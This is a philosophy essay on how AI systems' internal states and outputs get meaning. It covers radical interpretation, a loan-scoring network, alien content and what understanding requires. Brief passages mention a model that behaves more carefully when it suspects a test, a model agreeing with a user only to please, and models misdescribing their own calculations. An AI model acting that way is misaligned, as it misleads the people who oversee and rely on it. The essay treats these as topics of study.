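In 1973 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and knows nothing about the speaker's beliefs. The interpreter may use only the speaker's behaviour, such as which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances. Davidson called this task radical interpretation.

Suppose a speaker says "Es regnet" while rain is falling. The sentence could mean that it is raining or, if the speaker is badly mistaken about the weather, that the sun is shining. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution was to interpret charitably. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists two principles of charity, coherence and correspondence. Under coherence, the interpreter should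 find the speaker's beliefs mostly consistent. Under correspondence, the interpreter should find them mostly true by the interpreter's own standards.

Al-Khalfa, in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, stresses that Davidson used charity to explain how people's sentences and beliefs get their content, as well as to find out what people mean.

David Lewis replied in 1974 with an interpreter who has much more evidence. This interpreter knows every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what happens in his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis didn't consider this a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about anyone's brain. Chalmers points out that the task is more realistic for AI systems, because engineers can read their weights and activations. Chalmers's own version, computational interpretation, also lets the interpreter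 use the system's history and relevant facts about its surroundings.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the subject of his 1987 book of that name, is a way of predicting what a system will do. The interpreter treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict that it will take an undefended queen. According to Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, and there is no deeper fact about whether it "really" has them. Chalmers groups Dennett with Davidson as a behaviourist about interpretation.

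The difference in evidence matters when a model suspects it is being tested but prints nothing about it. Lewis's interpreter could find the suspicion in the activations, even before it had affected anything the model did. Davidson's and Dennett's interpreters might eventually find it too, but they would need some difference in behaviour, such as the model taking more care in tests than in ordinary use.

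Charity alone also leaves reference undetermined. Putnam's permutation argument implies that an interpreter who only tries to make sentences true can't tell whether "Rhine" refers to the Rhine or the Rhône. Davidson accepted this and thought it harmless, because each whole sentence is true under the same conditions on both interpretations.

Interpretivism does not make all content derived. On this view, Karl would have his beliefs even if nobody ever tried to interpret him, since the facts about him and the principles of interpretation already determine which interpretation is best. The view is harder to defend as a complete explanation of content, because Davidson's principle of charity measures the speaker's beliefs against the interpreter's, so the interpreter must already have beliefs. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* reports that Davidson concluded that only creatures in communication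 with others can think. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how a world without any content could come to contain two interpreters.

### Content as a gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan makes content depend on interpretation in a different way. She distinguishes two kinds of content that scientists assign to a system and argues that only one belongs to the theory of how the system works.

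One of her examples is a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise of how people reach for things. The brain computes where the hand is and where the target is, and subtracts one position from the other. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (7, 5), the result is

(7, 5) − (2, 1) = (5, 4),

which says how far the hand has to move in each direction. Egan observes that a sailor could do the same calculation. If his ship lies 2 km east and 1 km north of its home port, and a buried treasure lies 7 km east and 5 km north of it, he has to go 5 km east and 4 km north. The mechanism subtracts vectors in both cases. Its states represent numbers and vectors, which Egan calls their mathematical content, and they would have this content in any surroundings.

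The states' cognitive content is that they represent a hand and a cup. Egan calls this an "intentional gloss", which scientists add to show how subtracting vectors helps a person pick up a cup. The gloss depends on what the scientists want to explain and what their readers will find easy to follow.

Egan illustrates this with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects. An exact duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, has states that vary with shadows, and it helps its owner see just as well. A scientist writes a textbook for both planets and says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. The textbook is accurate, but readers on Earth need an appendix explaining how anyone sees the edge of a table. According to Egan, "edge" is a more useful label for those readers, but nothing in nature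 makes it more correct than "edgedow".

The same distinction applies to the language models that appear to name capitals by adding a vector. Their computation adds one list of numbers to another. The added vector would represent the relation between a country and its capital if a researcher wanted to explain the models' success at geography, but only a pattern in how people write about countries if the researcher wanted to explain their success at predicting text.

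The realists whom Egan opposes, such as Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that a natural relation like causation or biological function determines what a state represents, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. They hope to use this relation to explain how a physical world can contain intentionality. They think a gloss can't explain this, because the scientists who write it already have thoughts about edges and cups, and if the content of those thoughts were also a gloss, someone else would have to supply it. Egan's account may correctly describe how scientists label the parts of a mechanism, but it doesn't explain where the content of the scientists' own thoughts comes from.

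Realists can also question how much content Egan has moved into the gloss. Her theory itself includes facts about the normal environment, for example that sharp changes of brightness usually occur at the boundaries of objects. A realist could say that these facts, together with how the system uses its states, make the states about boundaries. Mathematical content also depends at least partly on interpretation. The electronic gate discussed earlier computes AND or OR depending on which voltage stands for 1, so someone who holds that only the mathematical content is real still has to say which function the gate computes.

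### What "high risk" means

*Making AI Intelligible*, by Cappelen and Dever, opens with a more practical case. Lucie applies for a loan, and her bank consults SmartCredit, a neural network trained to assess borrowers. It classifies her as "high risk", and the bank turns her down. She might reasonably ask what the output means and what makes it mean that.

Engineers could show her every step of the calculation, but that wouldn't answer her question. Suppose another company trains the same program on an identical table of numbers, but a 1 in the last column of its table means that a customer moved to a rival bank, rather than that the customer failed to repay a loan. The two networks end up with identical weights, like the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth, but an output of 1 means a likely defaulter in the first network and a customer likely to leave in the second.

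The calculation can also mislead us into confusing the cues the network relies on with what its output means. Even if SmartCredit gives great weight to how often people move house, "high risk" need not mean "moves house often". A doctor may recognize a malignant mole by its ragged edge, but she doesn't mean "ragged-edged" when she calls it malignant.

The book therefore explains the output's meaning by facts outside the program. It adapts Kripke's account, on which an act of naming anchors a word to what it refers to and speakers then pass the word on. SmartCredit's output is anchored by training, in which people labelled past borrowers as high or low risk and the network learned to apply the same labels to new ones. But some of the labels were probably wrong. If the output meant whatever all the borrowers labelled "high risk" had in common, a few clerical errors would change its meaning,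 and SmartCredit could never be wrong about the mislabelled borrowers. The account has to allow training to anchor the output to being high risk even though some borrowers with that label were not high risk.

SmartCredit presumably lacks the intention that Kripke required of anyone who takes over a name. In response, Cappelen and Dever try to separate what is essential in such theories from what merely reflects how humans do things. To do this, they adapt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's principle that the correct interpretation is the one that maximizes the speaker's knowledge. Since SmartCredit may not know anything, their version concerns what the interpreter, here the bank, can come to know from the output.

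This rule explains why a chain of uses should matter to meaning. People use names to pass on information about things they can't observe, and a chain that leads back to the thing makes this possible. If training passes on information about borrowers without the machine intending to, then intention is only the means by which humans pass information on.

However, the rule can't simply count pieces of knowledge. Suppose SmartCredit classifies 1,000 applicants and is right about 900. If its outputs are about the risk of lending to people, the bank learns at most 900 things. If they mean only that an internal score was above or below some threshold, every output is true and the bank learns 1,000 things, none of them useful for lending. So the rule has to reflect what the interpreter wants to know, and to that extent the content of the output depends on the bank's interests.

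Al-Khalfa finds a related problem in the version that concerns the speaker's knowledge. A man meets a butcher called Jones at the market. The next day he sees a stranger raking leaves, mistakes him for Jones, and thinks "Jones is raking leaves". His word "Jones" still refers to the butcher, so the thought is false if the butcher is asleep. Now suppose a painter has asked the man to memorize what Jones looks like, so he watches the stranger closely. For each thing he notices, he accepts two sentences, "Jones is like that" and "this guy is like that". Both express something he knows if "Jones" refers to the stranger, but only the second does if it refers to the butcher. In Al-Khalfa's example, which has three such observations, twelve of the man's sentences express knowledge on the wrong interpretation and only seven on the right one.

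Counting each known fact once, however many sentences express it, reverses the result to five against seven. But if the man also has thoughts about the butcher that don't use the name, such as "that guy was at the market", both interpretations reach seven and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Al-Khalfa doesn't discuss AI, and changing whose knowledge counts might avoid some of these problems, but not obviously all of them. Suppose the bank has accidentally merged Lucie's file with that of another customer of the same name, who has a much longer credit history. The bank would learn more from SmartCredit's output by taking it to be about the other woman. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the bank wanted to know about the applicant. That seems right, but then the bank's question determines whom the output is about, and the amount of knowledge no longer matters much.

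In *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, Mścisławski (2022) complains that it gives no account of what content is and moves from one theory to another without enough justification. The book uses Kripke's account for the label "high risk", a theory of mental files for names such as "Lucie", and a theory based on functions for the act of applying the label to her. Names and predicates might get their contents in different ways, which would justify using different theories, but then something has to determine which theory applies where. It is hard to see what that could be without an account of what content is.

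The book considers the view that the bank doesn't need content, because an output is only evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. On this view, "high risk" on the screen doesn't mean anything about Lucie, and it is evidence only because people who get this output often fail to repay. But such evidence can mislead someone without being wrong. For example, a detector for stop signs might respond to some pattern S, which nearly all stop signs and hardly any other things display. If someone puts stickers on a speed-limit sign so that it displays S, the detector has correctly indicated S, and only the person who relied on it has made a mistake. If the output means "stop sign", however, the detector itself was wrong. Lucie has a similar interest in being able to say that SmartCredit was wrong about her, and not just that the bank drew a poor inference from its screen.

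### A property without a name

According to Nikhil Mahant's review, Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human ones. Cappelen and Dever drop this premise in a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). They argue that an AI system could have contents that no human language expresses, and that it could get its contents in a way that no human does.

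In their example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a program medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and much else. The program identifies a crucial factor and points to some instances of it, including several hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, which would be easy to deal with. But it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so people wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

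Some invented numbers show how such a case could look from inside a network. Suppose it makes a forecast for each of 1,000 towns, and that one internal state, G, is active for 400 of them. The researchers look for an English description of these towns, and the best they can find is "damp housing":

| | Towns | Towns where lifespans fall |
|---|---|---|
| G active, damp housing | 320 | 288 (90%) |
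| G active, no damp housing | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| G inactive, damp housing | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| G inactive, no damp housing | 520 | 52 (10%) |

The label fits G in 840 of the 1,000 towns, and damp housing predicts falling lifespans fairly well, since they fall in 74% of damp towns and about 21% of the others. But once we know whether G is active, damp housing makes no further difference to the prediction, so G doesn't track damp.

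Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that a good enough interpreter could always find a translation, a claim Davidson might have made. First, an interpreter could recognize that a system is sorting things intelligently and still have no category that sorts them the same way. Second, radical interpretation works by attributing beliefs and desires, which the system may not have. Cappelen and Dever take Davidson to conclude that beings too unlike us wouldn't count as having a language, but they think a failure to translate may only show the limits of our vocabulary.

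Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a model may divide up the world differently than we do, even though it learned from human texts, because its training and standards of success differ so much from ours. Their argument supports this as a possibility but doesn't show that it is likely, since training a model to predict human texts strongly favors keeping track of human categories.

### Foreign content or none

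Cappelen and Dever use a story about a pet rock to ask why we should believe that G represents anything if nobody can say what it represents. Alex claims that his rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, follows no conventions and has no causal connection with any speaker. Alex answers that these are human ways of having content, and that rocks have content by having quartz crystals in certain places.

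Alex's answer fails because nothing about the crystals could explain why the rock would be right in some situations and wrong in others. Cappelen and Dever compare this to asking what a recession would be in a society without money. Changes in how people barter could be a recession because they could slow economic growth, but everyone needing a haircut could not. Likewise, an unfamiliar source of content has to be able to do what content does.

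For example, they suggest that what GPT-3, an early language model, means by "snow is white" might depend partly on how Common Crawl, the archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores web pages. This is less arbitrary than the crystals, since the archive's methods affected what the model learned. But that influence doesn't explain how the methods make the sentence true in some circumstances and false in others.

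Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the states that carry the content and help predict what happens when researchers alter them. Most of these requirements suggest tests that researchers could run on G without having a word for what it tracks.

They could start by testing G on towns that weren't in the training data. If G no longer predicts anything there, it was probably tracking quirks of the original records. If G still predicts, they could apply Harding's test of use by switching G off for a town and seeing whether the network forecasts longer lives.

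Error is harder to test, because saying that G is wrong about a town seems to require an independent way of knowing what the town is like. But researchers can sometimes detect an error without having a word for the property. Suppose G is active for a town whose hospital records contain a mistake. When researchers correct the records, G becomes inactive, and the new forecast turns out to be right. It is then reasonable to say that G had misrepresented the town. If a second network, trained separately on different kinds of records, has a state that picks out nearly the same towns, it is more likely that G's towns share something besides being grouped together by one program.

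None of this would prove that G is about the towns. A sceptic could say that it classifies records, or that it is only evidence of falling lifespans. Answering the sceptic requires one of the theories already discussed, for instance by arguing that training preserved G because it tracked something in the towns. But the sceptic could raise the same objections to a state that fitted "damp housing" perfectly, so the lack of an English word for G doesn't weaken the case that it has content.

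### What an English label leaves out

If researchers call G "damp housing", they are wrong about 160 towns. In 80 of them, G is active although the houses are dry, and lifespans are falling in 72 of those. A health department that relied on the label would ignore these towns. It would also spend money on the 80 damp towns where G is inactive. In the other damp towns it would dry out houses, which may help nobody if damp isn't the cause. The researchers would also misjudge the network's errors, because they would count G as mistaken whenever it is active for a dry town.

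An approximate label can still be useful. Cappelen and Dever use the term "bridging" for finding a content of ours that corresponds to the foreign one without being the same. People do this with one another. "Ouch" expresses pain rather than reporting it, but someone who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will be roughly right. A description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. "Damp housing" could serve as a bridge, provided that people remember where it fails.

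The alternative is to adopt the foreign concept by introducing a new word. Cappelen and Dever use "gloobish" and distinguish two ways of giving it a meaning. It could mean "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy to stipulate but gives people very little understanding of the concept, just as someone who knows no Greek could define a word to mean whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means. Or "gloobish" could mean the property itself, with the system's use explaining how the word came to have that meaning. People could then say that a town was gloobish before anyone built the program, and investigate what gloobish towns have in common.

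The second way is more useful, but Cappelen and Dever aren't sure it is available. People usually defer to those who know more about a subject, and a program may not know anything in the relevant sense. This difficulty doesn't seem serious, given how people ordinarily name things. Doctors can name a disease after seeing a few patients, long before they know its cause, and they don't defer to the patients. If G reliably leads researchers to examples, the researchers could name the property from those examples, much as people named water.

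This works only if G functions as a predicate, sorting things into those that have a property and those that don't. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that draws maps and keeps redesigning its own methods until it combines spatial, temporal and political relations in ways nobody can follow. No single new word would translate part of such a map. Chalmers accepts that a log of a system's thoughts may need new notation for contents that our sentences can't express, and that even the new notation may capture them imperfectly.

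Cappelen and Dever note that European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. If the bank tells Lucie that SmartCredit rejected her because of "unstable income", but that label only partly fits the state that led to the rejection, she could spend a year in a steady job and be rejected again.

Cappelen and Dever see the same problem in attempts to give AI systems rules. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. A system without the concept of harm can't follow this rule as people understand it, though it might have a concept that comes close. Cappelen and Dever suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing help determine what that concept applies to. If engineers found a state that usually fitted the label "harm", they would also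 have to look for injuries it didn't respond to.

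## What understanding requires besides content

A thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature of the room and controls the heating. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the state will be wrong about the room. On several of the theories discussed so far, the state therefore has a simple content, such as that the room is at 60 degrees. But hardly anyone would say that a thermostat understands heat. A state of a language model could likewise be about the Rhine without the model understanding anything about rivers. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that a model's states can be about the world, point out that this doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

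Philosophers have suggested that what the thermostat lacks is beliefs and desires that work together, unity of purpose, representations of its own states, or consciousness. They usually propose these as requirements for having a mind or being an agent, and understanding might require less.

### Beliefs and desires that work together

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. But they think beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines each attitude partly in terms of the other. People desire something if they are inclined to do whatever would achieve it if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they are inclined to do whatever would get them what they want if that belief and their other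 beliefs were true. For example, someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but leave it at home if they want to get wet.

A thermostat fits a crude version of this definition, since it turns on the heating when its reading is below its setting. Interpretivists can reply that they attribute beliefs and desires only where these best explain what a system does, and a wiring diagram is enough to explain what a thermostat does.

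A bare language model can only produce text, so one might doubt that it acts at all. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person whose whole life consisted of exchanging written messages could still have beliefs and desires. They find suggestive evidence in experiments with games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. In 2024 Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after playing the responder. Coding agents provide newer evidence, because they break large tasks into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails.

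Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently. If a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia but recommends the Sydney Opera House to someone visiting the capital, it is hard to say what it believes. They outline two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess with you today has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers might vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

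The first reply sets a very low bar for having beliefs. If each conversation can produce a new agent, a defender could claim that each answer does too, and then no inconsistency would ever count against a model. Defenders therefore have to require at least that a model be consistent within a conversation. The second reply implies that something inside the model stays the same while its answers vary. Researchers could in principle check this, but their tools are not yet reliable. Millière and Buckner describe probes that had learned to distinguish true statements from false ones but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

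Goldstein and Levinstein mention three more difficulties with attributing beliefs and desires to agents. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training produces tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. The first seems minor, because most employees also get their tasks from someone else. A file of notes, like the one the barge agent keeps, would remove much of the second. The third remains, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have stable dispositions to act.

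Even if they don't, they may still understand something. A chemist who had lost all motivation would presumably still understand why hydrogen burns.

### Unity of purpose

Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an agent's goals must also fit together to some extent. Instrumentalism about representation, such as Dennett's, already includes this requirement. Instrumentalists attribute goals and beliefs to a system because its behaviour forms a sensible pattern, and behaviour that constantly undermined itself wouldn't form one. Realists attribute each representation separately, because of the internal mechanism behind it, so they could find a system that has many genuine representations but whose actions work against each other. Shea thinks that realists need to add coherence to their account of agency.

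In his example, a man at a buffet wants food and also wants his friends to respect him. He has to weigh these goals fairly consistently, because if he sacrificed respect to get food at one moment and food to get respect at the next, he might end up with little of either.

The same thing could happen to the agent that plans routes for barges, if its goals are to save fuel and time. Suppose in the morning it has a barge burn 200 extra litres of fuel to gain an hour. In the afternoon it slows the barge down, which saves 150 litres but loses the hour. The barge arrives when it would have arrived anyway and has used 50 litres more. Each decision may have been an excellent way to pursue one of the goals.

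People often act incoherently, so Shea doesn't require perfect coherence. He treats the mechanisms that produce coherence as one dimension on which a system can be more or less of an agent. These mechanisms matter more as a system gets better at pursuing goals, since it then has more ways to undo its own work.

The thermostat shows that coherent goals are not enough for understanding, because a system with only one goal can't have conflicting goals. Understanding a subject doesn't seem to require very coherent goals either. Someone who keeps promising to work less and then accepting new projects can still be an excellent chemist. Coherence among beliefs is more relevant. A student who says that burning neither creates nor destroys matter, and then gives an answer in which several grams of oxygen disappear, hasn't fully understood the principle.

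### Representations of its own states

A student who realizes that she is guessing can look up the answer. Realizing this requires a higher-order representation, which is a state about another of her own states. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in a 2026 paper that there is some inconclusive evidence of such representations in language models. These representations could explain how models describe and predict their own behaviour.

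A higher-order representation is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a hypothetical creature trained to call out when it sees red. When it calls out at a red apple, it may be responding to the apple or to a representation of its own experience of red, and its behaviour could be the same either way. Language models raise a similar problem because everything a model does involves computing with its own activations. A correct report that depends on those activations therefore doesn't show that one of the model's states represents another.

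*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes stricter criteria. A model's report of its own state must be accurate, and the model must not have inferred it by reading its earlier output. The model must also have some internal recognition of the state before putting it into words, so an impulse to say "love" that comes out as the word "love" doesn't count.

Suppose researchers amplify a model's direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. If it writes two paragraphs about bridges before answering that it seems preoccupied with them, it could have learned this from the paragraphs. If its first words are "a bridge", the amplified state may have produced them directly. Better evidence that the model noticed the change would be a separate state that becomes active when researchers amplify any of many different concepts,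 and that the model needs in order to report anything unusual.

Some philosophers think even this is not enough. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that the "lightweight account" leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection. On this account, a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour.

A higher-order representation doesn't produce understanding on its own. Engineers could give a thermostat a warning light that comes on when the sensor's readings change too quickly to be right. The thermostat would have a state about the reliability of its own readings, but it would understand heat no better than before. It isn't clear that understanding needs such representations either. A small child can understand that a cup will fall if she lets go of it, even though she may not yet have thoughts about her own thoughts.

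### Consciousness

Another suggestion is that the thermostat doesn't understand heat because it experiences nothing. Requiring experience is different from requiring higher-order representation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), for example, accepts a form of introspection that presumably involves no conscious experience.

Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but they report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. One reason is that transformers seem to lack features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as feedback loops and a global workspace, which makes information available to many parts of a system at once.

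Newer evidence complicates the point about the workspace. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that a band of intermediate layers in its model Claude contains something like a workspace, which they call "J-space". The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the workspace theory, find several close similarities between J-space and the human workspace. But they urge caution about comparisons with the human mind, because Claude has a different architecture and sense of self, no body, and no lasting memory of events. The commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) also include an independent replication of some of the findings in a model with public weights. These results matter a great deal if the workspace theory is correct, but much less to someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue.

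Whether any of this bears on understanding depends on how understanding is related to consciousness. The copyist of hieroglyphs is conscious but doesn't understand what he copies, so consciousness is not sufficient for understanding. A chemist in dreamless sleep still understands chemistry, so understanding doesn't require being conscious at the time. Someone who agrees with Searle can say that the chemist's understanding must at least be able to become conscious. But this needs an argument, since her understanding might consist only in her ability to answer questions and notice mistakes when she wakes up.

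### Goals and models without a mind

Researchers who want to predict what an AI system will do can't wait for philosophers to settle these questions. Chalmers avoids them by using "attitude" so broadly that even a thermostat can have a goal. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes, and he also broadens what they can be about. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings represents them as being a certain way and can be wrong, even though it isn't made of anything like sentences.

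Chalmers argues that even if AI systems have no beliefs because they lack some feature, such as consciousness, free will or understanding, we can define generalized attitudes that don't require that feature. Attributing these attitudes must still help predict behaviour, so the notion isn't empty. If a system has a goal, it should tend to do what will achieve that goal according to its model of the world.

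This approach also makes it easier to describe unstable answers. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, Chalmers would say it has a false belief. If its answer depends on the question's wording, he suggests treating the case as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", which also occurs in people.

Even thermostats have generalized attitudes, so having them can't distinguish a system that understands heat from one that doesn't. Having them also doesn't settle whether achieving its goals matters to a system. A thermostat whose goal is 70 degrees isn't harmed when someone opens a window. Goldstein and Levinstein note that on one important view, harming someone means frustrating their desires, so it matters whether a model's goals are desires in the ordinary sense.

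Chalmers thinks disputes about this are partly verbal, since "belief" may stand for several related notions and a system could satisfy some but not others. Millière and Buckner see the same problem with "reasoning" and "understanding", which researchers in different fields use differently. They also describe opinion about language models as starkly polarized. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest form of inflationism, the view that at least some descriptions of language models in mental terms are correct, as perhaps the natural starting point. Even if that view is right, we still need to determine which descriptions are correct.

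### Which additions depend on the world

Coherence depends partly on how a system's states fit together and partly on its surroundings, which help determine whether its actions undermine each other. If a lock on the river had been due to close at noon, hurrying in the morning and slowing down in the afternoon would have made sense. The internal part is the agent's fairly constant way of weighing fuel against time.

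The coherence of beliefs can also depend on the world. Suppose a model has separate states for "the Rhine" and "the Rhein" and has never connected them. It represents the Rhine as open to barges and the Rhein as closed. If the states' contents depend on which river they are about, they contradict each other, because both names refer to the same river. Their narrow contents are still consistent. Narrow coherence is more relevant to how well the model reasons, because the model couldn't discover the conflict by reasoning alone.

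Higher-order representations are about states inside the system, but this doesn't make their content wholly internal. If a model represents that it is thinking about the Rhine, its duplicate beside a different river represents that it is thinking about that river. Consciousness depends most clearly on the physical carrier. On most theories, the model and its duplicate would be equally conscious, and on some, whether they were conscious would depend on the choice of computer chip.

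Knowledge is different, because nobody can know something that isn't true. Suppose writers on another planet, where matter behaves differently, invented our chemistry for a series of novels, and their books happen to match ours letter for letter. Two models, one trained on each planet's books, could again have the same weights. They would be equally good at connecting one statement with another, but only ours could know how hydrogen burns. The other might still understand the chemistry of the novels, just as a historian can understand the theory of phlogiston without believing it.

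Truth isn't enough for knowledge. The swamp model, whose random weights happen to match those of a trained model, gives true answers by luck. The trained model's answers depend on texts that chemists wrote after doing experiments, so if hydrogen behaved differently, the texts and the answers would have been different too. If understanding requires knowledge, the swamp model doesn't understand chemistry. It might understand chemistry if understanding consists in having the right internal connections between ideas, provided its states are about anything.

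### A model that answers chemistry questions

A user asks a language model how much water forms when 4 grams of hydrogen burn in 32 grams of oxygen, and it correctly prints "36 grams". Hydrogen combines with about eight times its own weight of oxygen. For h grams of hydrogen and o grams of oxygen,

water = 9 × min(h, o/8),

where "min" selects the smaller number. But a system that merely added the two weights would also have printed 36.

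| Hydrogen | Oxygen | Sum of the weights | Water formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 g | 32 g | 36 g | 36 g |
| 4 g | 40 g | 44 g | 36 g |
| 6 g | 40 g | 46 g | 45 g |

In the second case 8 grams of oxygen are left over, and in the third 1 gram of hydrogen. If an exam always gave matching amounts, a model could get full marks just by adding them. Millière and Buckner warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, either because they rely on such a shortcut or because the question was in their training data. Conversely, a model with a good grasp of the chemistry might still get the arithmetic wrong.

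Some philosophers treat a correct answer as good evidence of a mind. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 argument by Cappelen and Dever that when people say a model has answered a question, they are justified in meaning it literally, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. But people would also say that the system that adds has answered the question, so Cappelen and Dever would need to know more to say which of the two systems understood it.

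*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, focuses on the kind of understanding that consists in seeing connections. A central question for them would be whether the model has replaced separate memorized facts with a compact mechanism that connects them. This can happen during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which a small network learned to add as people do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first the network had memorized the answers in its training data, so it got all of those sums right but failed on most others. It later developed a general method and then lost the memorized answers.

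Researchers could look for something similar in the chemistry model by changing the state that carries the amount of oxygen from 32 grams to 40. If the model uses the rule, it should still print 36 grams of water, but it should now print 8 grams of oxygen when asked what is left over. A model that adds the two masses would print 44 grams of water.

Goldstein and Levinstein would also want to know whether the model gives the same answer however the user phrases the question, and whether an agent built on it would order the right amount of oxygen for an experiment. If the user insists that the answer is 44 and the model agrees, they would need to know whether the model has changed its belief or is only trying to please. Shea would ask whether the model weighs accuracy against pleasing people in a consistent way, though this bears more on whether it is an agent than on whether it understands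 chemistry.

Those who think understanding requires higher-order representations need to know whether some state of the model distinguishes answers it has worked out from guesses. On the philosopher Paul Boghossian's related account, the model has reasoned its way to 36 only if it takes the weights and the rule as support for that answer. The steps a model writes down are poor evidence of whether it does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate, and Millière and Buckner cite studies in which models trained on nonsensical steps sometimes did better than others.

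If understanding requires consciousness, no test about grams of water can show whether the model understands without a theory of which systems are conscious. If understanding requires knowledge, researchers have to look outside the model at where its rule came from, because the model could have used a wrong rule just as consistently if all its sources had given the ratio as seven to one.
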